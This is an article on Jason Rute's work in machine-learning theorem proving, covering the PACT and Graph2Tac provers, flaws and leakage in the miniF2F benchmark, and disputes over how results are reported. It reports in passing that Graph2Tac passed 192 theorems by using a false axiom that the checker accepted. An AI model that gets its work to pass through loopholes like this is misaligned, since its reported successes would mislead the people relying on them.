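# Jason Rute on AI theorem proving: benchmarks, claims and the pace of progress

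## Jason Rute's background and the provers they helped build

Jason Rute is a former mathematical logician who builds machine-learning systems that prove theorems. Since 2019 Rute has also publicly examined other groups' results, mostly on the Lean Zulip, the chat forum for Lean users. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a machine checks every step. Coq (now Rocq) and Isabelle are two others. The checker rejects wrong proofs, so any single success is easy to trust. A headline such as "our AI proves 80% of these problems" is harder to interpret, and Rute had helped to produce a few such percentages before taking up the question of what they mean.

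After a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering, mathematics and philosophy, Rute worked for a while on Flyspeck, Tom Hales's project to verify by machine a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. The 2017 paper on the finished proof lists Rute among its 22 authors. Rute then turned to logic, completing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon under Jeremy Avigad from 2008 to 2013 and holding research posts in Hawaii and at Penn State until 2017, according to Rute's online CV. The research covered computability theory, which studies what algorithms can calculate in principle, and algorithmic randomness, which asks when a single infinite sequence counts as random. From April 2018 Rute was a data scientist at CIBO Technologies, where the work included statistics for crop models.

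In May 2019, Rute (2019) told the Lean forum in *AI and theorem proving* that their interest in proof assistants had lapsed after Flyspeck, and that Lean and recent advances in AI had revived it. Rute described themself as an "interested outsider" to the research. In November 2021 Rute joined the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and the title slide of *The Last Mile*, a talk from January 2025, still lists IBM as Rute's affiliation. Later that year Rute moved to the French company Mistral AI, which Rute (2025) names as their employer on the social network Bluesky. Rute's job advert, *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI*, describes a new team there that aims to combine a prover, a proof agent and an autoformalizer (a translator from ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language) in one model. Mistral has since released *Leanstral 1.5*, a proof agent for Lean.

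### One small theorem, and how a machine might prove it

Two different integers have a nonzero difference. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, use this fact as their teaching example. With new names for the variables and the theorem, it looks like this in Lean 3, the version of the time:

```
theorem diff_ne_zero : ∀ (x y : ℤ), x ≠ y → x - y ≠ 0 :=
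begin
  intros x y h hxy,
  apply h,
  apply int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hxy,
end
```

The first line states formally that for all integers x and y, if x ≠ y, then x − y ≠ 0. Lean checks only that the proof proves the formal statement as written, and cannot check whether that statement matches the problem somebody had in mind.

The three lines between `begin` and `end` are tactics, commands that each carry out one step. Between steps Lean keeps a tactic state, made up of the current hypotheses and the goal still to prove. The first tactic names the two integers and the hypothesis h that they differ. In Lean "not equal" means "equality would give a contradiction", so the same tactic also assumes x − y = 0, under the name hxy, and leaves a contradiction as the goal. The hypothesis h turns any proof of x = y into a contradiction, so `apply h` changes the goal to x = y. The last tactic closes this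 one remaining goal with the library lemma that two numbers are equal if their difference is zero.

The tactics assemble a proof term, a single nested expression that contains the whole argument. The kernel, Lean's small trusted core, makes the final check of that term. Anyone without a proof can write the placeholder `sorry` instead, and Lean then treats the theorem as incomplete.

A neural prover of the kind Rute worked on automates the choice of tactics. It passes the tactic state to a model, which returns a list of candidate next tactics with a score for each. Lean runs them, and the prover discards the many that fail with an error. Each tactic that works produces a new tactic state, which joins a queue. The prover takes the most promising state from the queue, queries the model again, and repeats until some state has no goals left or the budget runs out. Some tactics split a goal into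 two or more (induction leaves a base case and a step), and the prover must close all of them. Bad suggestions slow the search but don't affect the correctness of a proof.

To calculate the success rate, the researchers set aside some theorems, give the prover the same budget for each, and divide the number it proves by the number it tried. The result depends on the choice of theorems, the size of the budget and the training data, as well as the quality of the model.

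### PACT: more lessons from the same proofs

Before anyone could train a model on Lean, an outside program had to be able to communicate with it. In January 2020, Rute tried to do this through the server that Lean runs for text editors (*ML for Lean*, Rute 2020). One exchange took about 0.1 seconds. Sending some 32 goals at once cut this to about 7 milliseconds each, compared with 3 for HOList, Google's environment for another proof assistant. On 28 January Rute posted a prototype and thought the approach possible. The next day, after reading Minchao Wu's code connecting Lean to Mathematica, Rute admitted being "too quick to claim victory" because, among other flaws, the goals that Lean prints are not always valid Lean input.

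A year later, Han, Rute and their co-authors published a system that ran its proof search inside Lean. It was trained with a method called PACT (proof artifact co-training). According to Rute's CV, Rute extracted the dataset of human tactic steps from Mathlib, Lean's large shared library, and worked with OpenAI to train a language model on it. Rute did their share of the work while at CIBO, according to a footnote in the paper.

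PACT addresses a shortage of training data. Mathlib then contained over 46,000 lemmas, but these gave only about 128,000 examples pairing a tactic state with the tactic a human wrote for it. A large language model memorizes a set that small very quickly, so Han and colleagues looked for more data in the proof terms.

In the small theorem above, the proof term comes down to h applied to the library lemma applied to hxy. Cut out the part after h and a hole remains. Lean can report what belongs there, namely a proof of x = y, and which variables and hypotheses are available. That report is the same tactic state a human faced before the third tactic. The extraction program walks through the whole tree of each proof term, records such a hole at every branch, and builds nine kinds of exercise from the records:

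| Exercise | Given | To predict | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next lemma | Tactic state | The lemma to apply first | 2.5 million |
| Proof term | Tactic state | The entire missing term | 2.9 million |
| Skip-proof | Term with a hole | The missing piece | 1.7 million |
| Type prediction | Term with a hole | What the missing piece must prove or produce | 1.7 million |
| State elaboration | Tactic state | The state with its hidden type information spelled out | 346,000 |
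| Term elaboration | Proof term | The term with its hidden type information spelled out | 1.0 million |
| Premise classification | Tactic state and one lemma | Whether the missing piece uses that lemma | 9.3 million |
| Local context | Tactic state | Which hypotheses the missing piece uses | 2.0 million |
| Theorem naming | Statement of a theorem | Its name in the library | 32,000 |

Together these make about 21.5 million examples, nearly 170 times the number of human tactic steps, and nobody had to write a new proof to get them.

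The model was a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, with 837 million parameters. It had already been trained on general web text and then on WebMath, a collection of GitHub code, scientific papers and mathematical questions and answers. For co-training, the team shuffled the nine exercises together with the human tactic steps and marked the task in each example with a keyword. Without the exercises, the model reached its best validation loss after one billion tokens and then began to overfit, whereas with them it kept improving for 71 billion.

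The model proved 32.2% of the test theorems when trained on tactic steps alone and 48.4% with co-training. When the team used the same exercises in a separate earlier stage, it proved 44.0%, so most of the gain came from the extra material and a smaller part from mixing it in. To check whether reducing overfitting would have worked as well, they tried dropout, a standard method, and got 33.6%. Size also mattered, as a smaller co-trained model with 121 million parameters proved 35.1%.

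The team hashed each theorem's name to a number between 0 and 1 and used it to assign 80% of theorems to training, 5% to validation and 15% to testing. The test set had 3,071 theorems, and none of their proofs appeared in the training split. The prover had at most ten minutes and 512 rounds of search per theorem, with five seconds per tactic, and could use only lemmas from earlier in the library. Han and colleagues point out that this split ignores chronology, and a test theorem may appear as a lemma in a training proof. A search of the crawled web data also found 595 test theorem names, some with a proof attached. Excluding those theorems, and 160 more whose names were too plain to search for, lowered the best score by one point, to 47.4%.

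A tougher test used 2,807 theorems that were added to mathlib over five weeks, after the team had collected its data. The model proved 37.1% of them, down from 48.4% on the original test set. That drop understates the change, because the new set was easier in one respect. Searching with a fixed list of tactics and no learning proved 9.9% of the original test set but 21.8% of the new one, so the model's lead over this method shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 15.3. Han and colleagues blame new definitions missing from the model's training data, yet still describe the result as "strong generalization". That seems generous, though a prover that could prove over a third of new library theorems was certainly useful in 2021.

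Lean users could try the model through `gptf`, a tactic that requests suggestions from it. Rute presented the dataset in January (*Lean Together 2021 ML talks*) and in March announced a talk with a live demonstration of the tactic (Rute 2021, *New Technologies in Mathematics Seminar at Harvard*). More than a third of the proofs the model found were shorter than the human originals. After going through a small sample, the team contributed 19 changes to Mathlib with the model as co-author.

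### Graph2Tac: definitions the network has never met

At IBM, Rute worked on the weakness that the new theorems had exposed. *Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024), on which Rute is one of three equal lead authors, presents a prover for Coq that can take in new definitions without retraining. The prover runs in Tactician, a platform by Lasse Blaauwbroek that lets learning programs suggest tactics inside Coq.

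The data come from 120 Coq packages on topics ranging from analysis to compilers. All their definitions and proof states form one graph of more than 250 million nodes. A node may stand for the application of a function, a quantifier or a variable. A variable needs no name because an edge links it to the quantifier that introduced it. When a formula uses a definition, such as addition, an edge leads to that definition's node, so it is clear which "+" is meant.

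No network of this kind can process a graph of that size at once. To handle a definition or proof state, the program starts at its root and follows the edges outward, stopping wherever it reaches the node of another definition. For a theorem, it includes the statement but not the proof, since using a theorem does not require knowing its proof. The program limits the resulting small graph to 1,024 nodes.

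During training, every definition in the training packages has an entry in a table: a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, which the network adjusts as it learns to predict tactics. A second task runs alongside. The network receives the small graph of a definition, with the definition's own entry blanked out, and has to calculate an embedding from the structure alone. In eight rounds each node updates its numbers from those of its neighbours. The network then averages over the nodes and turns the result, together with the numbers at the root, into one embedding. Both the calculated embedding u and the table entry v have length one, so the error on this task is

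L_def = 1 − u·v,

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. Training minimizes 1000·L_def + L_tactic, where L_tactic is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the tactic and arguments a human used.

When the finished prover is used on a package that is new to it, it processes the new definitions in order of dependency. If a package defines a group and then a property of that group, the prover first calculates an embedding for the group, adds it to the table, and uses it to calculate the property's embedding. The network can then use the new entries just as it uses the old ones, both to represent a goal and to pick a new lemma as the argument of a tactic.

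Tactician already had a much simpler way to adapt to new proofs, an online nearest-neighbour method (k-NN) that needs no training. It stores the 1,000 most recent tactic steps, compares the current proof state with the stored ones using hand-made features, and returns the tactics that people used in the most similar cases. It can only repeat a tactic exactly as somebody wrote it. Graph2Tac can fit a known tactic to new lemmas, but it has a fixed stock of tactics and doesn't learn from new proofs. In one package, k-NN proved a fact by copying the one-line proof of the two facts before it, while Graph2Tac failed. In another, a theorem about a newly defined group needed an existing lemma, and only Graph2Tac found it, on its first attempt.

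Blaauwbroek and colleagues held out entire packages for testing and drew 2,000 theorems from them at random. Each prover had ten minutes per theorem on a single CPU, apart from one transformer that also got a graphics processor. These are the shares proved, without two packages that the team left out:

| Prover | Proved in 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| Graph2Tac and online k-NN, half the time each | 33.2% |
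| Graph2Tac | 26.1% |
| Online k-NN | 25.8% |
| Graph2Tac's network without the definition task | 17.5% |
| CoqHammer | 17.4% |
| k-NN restricted to the training packages | 15.0% |
| Transformer with a graphics processor | 14.8% |
| Transformer on the CPU | 10.5% |
| Coq's built-in automation | 7.5% |

CoqHammer is a hammer, a tool that picks relevant library lemmas, sends the goal to external automatic provers and rebuilds their proof in Coq.

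The definition task improved the network's result by nearly nine points. In the 2019 post to the Lean forum, Rute had noted that many of the best provers still relied on hand-made features because neural networks were too slow, and had predicted that neural networks would win in the end. Five years later, Rute's own network beat k-NN, a lookup table, by only 0.3 points with a ten-minute limit (second and third rows), and k-NN was ahead under shorter limits. In a rougher comparison with published results, k-NN also outperformed most earlier neural provers for Coq. The paper concludes that many approaches in the literature "may be surprisingly weak" when they face new files or packages. It also notes that much of k-NN's strength appears to come from copying proofs in the same file.

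The low transformer scores don't apply to systems like the one behind PACT. The team trained its transformer from scratch on Coq proofs alone, partly to keep test material from leaking in through web text and partly to get models that an ordinary Coq user could run. The team acknowledges in the paper that larger pre-trained models might have done much better.

One of the two missing packages, *hott*, is absent because it replaces the standard library that CoqHammer depends on. The other, *tlc*, was left out because its developers had included an axiom that asserts a falsehood, which let them skip unfinished work. Anything can be proved from a falsehood, and Graph2Tac used the axiom for 192 of the 500 theorems sampled from that package (38.4%). Coq accepted all of those proofs, and the team noticed the problem only after the benchmark had run. Leaving the package out was surely right, though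 the team adds that its choice of packages heavily influences the final figures.

Both provers are history now, and nobody should take 48% or 33% as a sign of what AI can prove today.

### The Zulip channel

Rute also kept up a running commentary on new papers, adding posts after the 2019 survey until the thread grew unwieldy and then opening a successor, *AI and theorem proving continued* (2020). It starts with plain summaries of work from IBM, from the groups in Innsbruck and Prague, and from Florida, with a warning wherever Rute had not read a paper to the end. The forum also has a channel named Machine Learning for Theorem Proving, where Rute started many discussions and pointed people to the right place for others.

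Rute also maintained the public result tables for theorem proving on Papers with Code, a website that ranked machine-learning systems by benchmark. In *Maintaining Papers with Code for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), Rute described a personal rule of adding a table only if others could compete on the benchmark and at least two papers had used it. Rute advised taking such rankings "with a grain of salt" but kept them as the best way to promote the field among machine-learning researchers.

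In *Parting gift of my notes*, posted on 1 November 2021, the month of the move to IBM, Rute (2021) told the channel that a new opportunity would mean fewer posts and perhaps less freedom in them. Rute shared a set of notes on GitHub, *Thoughts on AI for theorem proving*, but calls them rough, compares them to a badly written series of blog posts and does not think anyone should cite them. The notes cover proof search, autoformalization, benchmarks and what users want from a prover, and a list of leftover topics at the end includes "issues of data leakage". Another heading is fast versus slow learning, a question Graph2Tac later addressed. Rute says in the introduction that they came to doubt much of their earlier thinking because of recent conversations with Blaauwbroek.

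The withdrawal was only partial. By January 2022 Rute was back with a long explanation of which mathematical objects a neural network can represent. In November 2022 a user named Tom Chen added entries to the table for miniF2F, a benchmark made largely of competition problems. Some of the table's columns were labeled "Pass@8" or "Pass@64". Rute first argued that these scores were directly comparable because the number was only how many runs the authors had averaged. About twenty minutes later Rute retracted this, since the number is how many attempts are allowed per theorem, and a higher one means more computing and usually a higher score.

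Rute had meanwhile suggested asking the authors before changing anything else, and tagged several of them. Kunhao Zheng, who had worked on miniF2F, answered within half an hour. Guillaume, who was also tagged, objected to including one entry at all, because its system had trained on machine-translated problems, many of which were in the miniF2F test set. Albert Jiang, later Rute's colleague at Mistral, agreed that the score did not count as a single attempt, but pointed out that the table already listed the entry under extra training data.

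## What miniF2F scores do and do not measure

MiniF2F, the benchmark whose result table Rute misread in November 2022, is a set of 488 formal statements that research groups use to compare their provers. Stanislas Polu of OpenAI, one of Rute's co-authors on PACT, announced an early version on the Lean Zulip in May 2021, and Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) described the finished set in *MiniF2F* that September. Until then most groups had tested on theorems held out from their own proof assistant's library, so nobody could directly compare a result for Lean with one for HOL Light. The name comes from "formal to formal", since the prover receives a formal statement and has to return a formal proof.

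The problems fall into two halves of 244, a validation half for tuning a prover and a test half for the final score. Zheng and colleagues split them at random within each type and difficulty level, so both halves have the same make-up:

| Source | Problems in each half |
|---|---|
| Algebra exercises from MATH, a collection graded by difficulty | 70 |
| Number theory exercises from MATH | 60 |
| AMC, an American school contest | 45 |
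| Other exercises in algebra, number theory and induction | 34 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 20 |
| AIME, a harder American contest | 15 |

A prover could score over 90% on miniF2F without solving a single IMO problem. The benchmark has few geometry and combinatorics problems because most proof assistants had little support for those subjects. People wrote all the statements by hand, spending about 15 minutes on each and half that reviewing it. In 2021 the set was complete for Lean and for Metamath, a proof assistant with one basic rule and no tactics, and partly complete for Isabelle and HOL Light.

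As a first baseline, the team ran OpenAI's prover GPT-f on the test half. In Lean, where it had trained with PACT, GPT-f proved 24.6% of the theorems with one attempt each and 29.2% with eight. In Metamath, it proved 1.3% with one attempt and 1.6% with eight. The PACT team's search without learning proved 18.0% with four tactics added to its fixed list.

One exercise, to prove that ab ≤ 1 if a² + b² = 2, shows where the gap between the two proof assistants came from. In Lean, GPT-f proved this in one line by calling `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, with three facts about squares. The fixed list of tactics included `nlinarith` without these facts, so it failed. GPT-f also failed in Metamath, where the same argument takes very many small steps.

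### Rute's warnings and Polu's reply

Rute had predicted this difficulty four months earlier, on the day of the announcement. In the forum thread opened by Polu (2021), *MiniF2F*, Rute welcomed the project. Rute had long wanted a standard benchmark and knew of no other that could be used to compare provers for different proof assistants. Rute suggested recruiting Coq, HOL4 and Mizar users to translate the problems, and keeping a list of results with each method's caveats next to its scores.

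But Rute warned that a comparison between proof assistants is as much a comparison of their libraries and tools as of the models. The baselines support this, since the Lean score was almost 20 times the Metamath score even though the training compute was similar and the test compute was the same.

Rute also thought the problems looked unlike the theorems people usually formalize in Lean, so a prover could score well without being a useful tool. The test set was also tiny, with about 50 of the 122 Lean problems in the first release. Rute feared that even a casual look at those could influence the design of a prover, and that a researcher writing a tactic specifically for such problems would need a lot of self-restraint. The next day Rute worried that these comments had sounded too negative and called the benchmark a great start.

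Polu agreed with every point, but meant miniF2F to measure reasoning through maths exercises, not usefulness to a typical Lean user. To measure usefulness, Polu recommended testing on theorems added to a library after the training data cutoff, as the PACT team had done. Polu knew that miniF2F would also measure libraries and tactics, and accepted that. This is fine as long as the score is credited to the model and the proof assistant together. The same method scored 24.6% with one proof assistant and 1.3% with another, so the two scores can't both measure the model's reasoning alone.

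### Aristotle and the 48 problems

In June 2024 the company Harmonic announced a prover called Aristotle. On the Lean Zulip, forum user Sid (2024) reported in *Aristotle* that the prover had scored 83% on miniF2F with the help of a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas symbolically. Without that help it scored 63%.

Rute replied on 11 June that several points needed clarifying and "frankly look suspicious". There was no paper. Harmonic had pooled the 488 problems and divided them again, into 392 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for testing. Rute understood this to mean that people had written proofs for the training problems, and he knew of no other group that trained on miniF2F so directly. Harmonic had also rewritten many statements because they were much easier than the original problems. Some covered only the easier direction of an "if and only if", for example.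 Johan Commelin, another forum member, said that everybody had been wishing for such corrections, if Harmonic had made them properly and would share them.

Rute liked the idea of adding computer algebra and could believe it worked well, but wanted to know what Harmonic meant by letting the system solve subproblems "in a trusted way". To evaluate the claim, Rute asked for a paper, the revised problems (or at least a list of the test problems) and the number of attempts per problem.

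The size of the test set was a real weakness, as a short calculation shows. On 48 problems, 83% means 40 solved. If the 48 are a random sample of similar problems, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share solved and n the number of problems. For p = 40/48 and n = 48 this gives 10.5 percentage points, so the underlying success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 73% and 94%. On the full test half of 244 problems, the same share would have a margin of just under 5 points.

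In July, Harmonic began releasing its revised problems with *One month in*, which reported a score of 90% on the company's validation set, or 43 of 48 problems. Rute had "so much (mostly negative) to say about this", but suspected that there was good work underneath. Rute objected that Harmonic still called its version "MiniF2F" and compared its score on 48 validation problems with other groups' scores on the original 244. Harmonic had also renamed the problems, which made them hard to match with the old ones, and had revised only the Lean statements of a benchmark meant for several proof assistants. If it also published its training proofs, they could end up in other models' training data and spoil the old benchmark for those models. Rute wondered about turning into an "Internet curmudgeon" and invited people to say so if the complaints were unreasonable.

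Aidan Swope of Harmonic replied the same day that the company would release the training and test problems but had no plans to release the proofs. Swope added a column with the original names within the hour. Harmonic had divided the problems again to test on unseen ones, whereas earlier groups had trained on the validation half. Because the new validation and test sets were random samples, Swope considered the results unbiased, but conceded that small sets meant higher variance.

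Rute disputed this last point. Many validation problems had no written proof to train on, and as far as Rute knew, other groups used them only for tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a prover learns from the proofs it finds itself. The test half already provided unseen problems. Rute may have been right about earlier work, but DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, published that August, did train on the validation half. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025) point this out in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* and complain that the prover's developers mention it in a single sentence and do not say how many of the proofs they used.

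Rute also suspected that much of Aristotle's advantage came from better training data, and asked whether rival provers would improve if they trained on the same proofs. Swope didn't doubt it, but said that hand-written proofs were by then a vanishingly small fraction of Harmonic's data. Sid asked how much search went into each answer, but Swope could not yet discuss parts of the method. Rute thanked Swope and said that Rute's own feelings had gone "from suspicion to mere annoyance". Two days later Harmonic released the training and test sets.

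That seems a fair conclusion. Swope had dealt with the complaints about secrecy over the problems, but Rute's question about the number of attempts and the comparison with other groups remained open. Random sampling makes a subset representative of the problems it came from, but it can't correct for 392 training problems of the same kind, which should raise a score, or for harder statements, which should lower it.

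### Leakage and the case for new problems

On the first day of the Aristotle thread, Rute had worried more broadly that miniF2F was "outliving its usefulness". One reason was that many groups now chose their training data with this benchmark in mind, and it was unclear whether their methods would work as well on unfinished Lean proofs or on that year's contests. Rute called this Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. Another reason was data leakage, since the statements had been online for three years and the contest problems behind them for longer, often with solutions. A public collection called Compfiles also contained formal versions of very similar problems, and Rute joked about training a model on it to see how it would do. The last reason was the number of rival versions of miniF2F.

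Nobody in these discussions could say how much leakage had raised the scores. In September 2021 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether the GPT-f baseline had any caveats. The only one Polu named was that the model had read web text that might include ordinary written proofs of the problems, though no Lean. Polu expected that removing those proofs would change nothing, and reported that the prover had done no worse than usual on contest problems from 2021, which were newer than its training data. Swope argued similarly in 2024 that Aristotle did about as well on new problems Harmonic had written, and that a formal proof is quite different from a written solution. But Swope said the company had not yet measured the effect of leakage, and Polu gave no figures either.

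Yousefzadeh and Cao go further and want benchmarks published with complete proofs. They note that the best provers still failed on most of miniF2F's IMO problems after formal proofs of those problems came out. This is weak evidence against leakage, since those provers may have finished training before the proofs appeared.

In June 2024 Joseph Myers, another regular on the forum, proposed a way around the problem. Many olympiads set new problems every year, so researchers can finish collecting training data and then test on the next contest. Rute was "very much in favor", and imagined a committee to translate each year's contests into Lean, Isabelle and Coq and persuade researchers to run their models, including older ones, on the translated problems. He expected this to be a lot of thankless work, which would explain why nobody had done it.

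George Tsoukalas, whose group was preparing PutnamBench, hoped to reduce the risk of leaked proofs by choosing problems that had no formal proof anywhere. Eric Wieser replied that statements nobody has proved formally are far more likely to be wrong. Tsoukalas agreed and described how a second person checked each formalization. Writing a formal proof is the surest way to check a statement, but the proof may leak if it is published.

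New contests avoid the leak, but each has few problems. In December 2025, Zeyu Zheng (2025) announced one such result on the forum in *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*. The result is more useful for being recent than for being precise, since one problem more or less would change the score by about eight percentage points. A yearly test as precise as miniF2F would need about 20 contests of this size, and putting together such a test is roughly the job Rute had in mind for the committee.

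### Easy mode

Myers had also asked how Harmonic handled problems that tell contestants to find something. Problem 5 of the 1997 IMO asks for all pairs of positive integers x and y with x^(y²) = y^x. In miniF2F it reads:

```
theorem imo_1997_p5 (x y : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < x ∧ 0 < y)
  (h₁ : x ^ y ^ 2 = y ^ x) :
  (x, y) = (1, 1) ∨ (x, y) = (16, 2) ∨ (x, y) = (27, 3)
```

The contestant has to find the three pairs, but the prover is given them and only has to show that there are no others. Forum members call this easy mode. Zheng and colleagues had adopted it as the best available approximation and warned that it is "at times, a much easier exercise". They usually treated multiple-choice questions the same way, stating only the correct option.

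In hard mode the prover must also supply the answer, which makes marking harder. A prover could define the solution set as "all pairs that satisfy the equation" and finish in one step. Lean would accept the proof, so somebody has to judge whether the answer is acceptable. Rute assumed that Harmonic had kept easy mode, and thought this was fine for a benchmark of provers because finding answers is a very different task that needs other tools. But Rute said nobody should claim to have solved an IMO problem after proving only the easy-mode version, and blamed overzealous researchers or PR departments for such claims.

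According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), by September 2026 four systems had proved all 672 PutnamBench problems with the answers supplied, and one, Midas Prover, had proved them all in hard mode, where the answers are not supplied.

### Wrong statements and the value of a stable benchmark

Rute's complaint about rival versions is in some tension with another remark in the same post. Rute was unsure whether miniF2F should keep improving or stay fixed, "warts and all", but preferred a stable benchmark and expected to be in the minority. A fixed set allows fair comparison of results from different years, but it also preserves every mistake and gives people more time to optimize for it.

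By July 2024 there were three versions of miniF2F for Lean 4 alone, and Rute called the situation a mess with no governing body. He recommended Kaiyu Yang's version as the one most papers probably used. Yang replied that he was surprised anyone used it. He said it was an automatic translation with some manual fixes, and that he had made it public only because a piece of software could not read private files. Another fork, listed as *MiniF2F* in Reservoir, Lean's package index, removes all the statements known to be false and strengthens many others.

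In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared every formal statement in miniF2F with the problem in words. They found discrepancies in more than half of the problems, and 16 unprovable statements, 13 of them in the test half. One was missing a pair of parentheses. Another, about cube roots, was false for some negative numbers because Mathlib defines fractional powers of negative numbers differently from school textbooks.

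Most of the mistakes made problems easier. One exercise asks for the distance between the two points where the parabola y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original Lean version gave the prover four coordinates and the equations they satisfy, while the corrected one describes the curves as sets of points in the plane. On 45 test problems that the team considered oversimplified, Goedel-Prover's score fell from 33 to 13 after the corrections.

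The team published two corrected versions. In v2s the words and the formal statement match, usually with the answer given. In v2c the prover has to find the answer to "determine" problems, and for multiple-choice questions it gets all the options. These are the shares of the test half that five provers solved with 32 attempts per problem:

| Prover | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |
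| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill (7B) | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Goedel-Prover | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |

These figures support Rute's preference more than one might expect. Scores on the original were 5 to 10 points too high, but the five provers ranked in the same order on it as on both corrected versions. Comparing scores across versions is more misleading. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored higher on the original (73.4%) than Goedel-Prover-V2 did on v2c (72.5%), but it trails by at least six points when both are tested on the same version. Rute's tolerance of easy mode is also fairly well supported, since scores fall by less than four points from v2s to v2c. The IMO problems are an exception, since the two strongest provers solved only about half as many in v2c as in the original.

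The same study tested a complete pipeline, in which one model translates the problem from words into Lean and another proves it. A solution counts only if the translation is faithful. Based on published scores of 97% for translation and 69% for proving, the pipeline should solve about two thirds of the problems, but the abstract gives a best result of about 36%. Much of the gap arises because another language model had assigned the 97% score, while Lean experts who checked the same translator's work put it at 66%.

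The best pipeline reached 70% on the corrected benchmark. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the abstract gives 40% for the original, while the detailed results list best scores of 49.2% on the test half and 54.9% on the validation half.

Even the corrected versions have faults. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on seven Lean variants of miniF2F. Their program certified eight defects in v2s and eight in v2c, including three counterexamples in each, although the 2025 team had promised a formal proof of every theorem. It certified none in Harmonic's version, which Rute had called "lobotomized", but the checks catch only certain kinds of mistake, so that version may still contain errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found that papers often don't name the version they used, the confusion Rute had predicted.

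### A perfect score

In July 2026 Mistral AI, Rute's employer, reported that Leanstral 1.5 had solved every problem in both halves of miniF2F. The original test half contains 13 statements that cannot be proved, so the highest valid score on it is 231 out of 244, or 94.7%. Mistral must have used a repaired version, but it did not identify which one in its announcement.

miniF2F scores no longer distinguish the strongest provers from one another, but they still distinguish small ones. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, October 2026) presents a prover whose training data, code and weights are all public. It solved 50.8% of the test half with 16 attempts per problem. HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier system of the same kind, reached about 40%, according to Yousefzadeh and Cao, and used roughly 90 times as much computing.

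## Counting compute and checking proofs: the DeepSeek-Prover cases

The amount of computing behind two benchmark scores can differ by far more than the factor of 90 between NanoProof and HyperTree Proof Search. Rute stressed this in May 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its first prover. A year later, its successor's results led to the more basic question of whether all the proofs counted in a score were valid.

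On 24 May 2024, Xin announced on the Lean Zulip that DeepSeek's model had proved 52% of miniF2F (Xin 2024, *DeepSeek-Prover*). The model writes a whole proof at once, whereas the provers Rute had built search tactic by tactic. Lean accepts or rejects the proof, and the next attempt starts from scratch. To create training data, DeepSeek had a language model translate 869,659 problems from ordinary language into Lean. The team discarded translations that a language model graded as poor and those with contradictory hypotheses. The prover then tried to prove each remaining statement and its negation in parallel, which saved time on false statements, and DeepSeek trained the next version on the proofs it found.

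### What 52% cost

DeepSeek reported pass@k scores, with k attempts per problem, for small and large k. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, it has a 0.3% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts and a 99.9% chance in 65,536, the number of attempts in one of DeepSeek's runs.

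The 52% figure pooled even more than that. DeepSeek's paper called it "cumulative" without defining the term, so Rute listed four possible meanings. Xin picked the third but described the fourth, in which a problem counts as solved if any version of the prover in the paper had solved it. The mix-up matters because the third meaning implied that the prover had also trained on its own correct proofs of the test problems. Xin said that DeepSeek had done this only with the validation half.

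Rute thought pooling attempts was legitimate in principle. When several ordinary machine-learning models give different answers, nobody knows which is right, so people average them or take a vote. In theorem proving, Lean identifies the correct attempt, and the failed ones only waste time.

But that makes it easy to raise a score by using more compute. As an example, Rute recalled Josef Urban claiming that automatic methods could prove 80% of the theorems in the library of Mizar, another proof assistant. Mario Carneiro replied that 80% had been a forecast, and Rute admitted the mistake and pointed instead to a figure of 75% that combined many solvers. In Rute's own Graph2Tac project, the best single solver proved about a quarter of the test theorems, and all 25 solvers the team had tried proved 50% between them, using 25 times the compute. In Rute's experience, the number of theorems proved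 grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of varied attempts, so each doubling of attempts adds about the same number. Rute therefore wanted authors to report inference compute (the computing used to attempt the problems) better, or benchmarks to cap it, as Graph2Tac did with its ten-minute limit.

Xin replied that DeepSeek could run miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem in 34 minutes, on two servers with eight A100 GPUs each, at an average of less than five seconds per problem. Xin did not say whether this meant the test half or the whole benchmark, but only the whole benchmark fits. Spread over 488 problems, 34 minutes is 4.2 seconds each, and over 244 it is 8.4. The cost was therefore about

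34 × 60 × 16 / 488 ≈ 67 GPU-seconds per problem.

Rute put it at 40 GPU-seconds and called that "quite reasonable". That figure matches five seconds on eight GPUs, so Rute had probably counted only one of the two servers. In a summary six days later, Rute gave an even lower GPU count, "two (good) GPUs".

Rute estimated three hours per problem for the run with 65,536 attempts, since it takes 2,048 batches of 32 at five seconds each. Those three hours use all 16 GPUs. At 67 GPU-seconds a batch, one problem takes about 38 GPU-hours, and the 244 test problems would take a single GPU over a year. With 64 attempts, the prover had solved 45.5% of the test half, or 111 problems (the paper first printed 46.3%, and Xin corrected it after Rute asked about a repeated number). The pooled score corresponds to 127 problems, so DeepSeek used at least a thousand times as much computing to solve 16 more.

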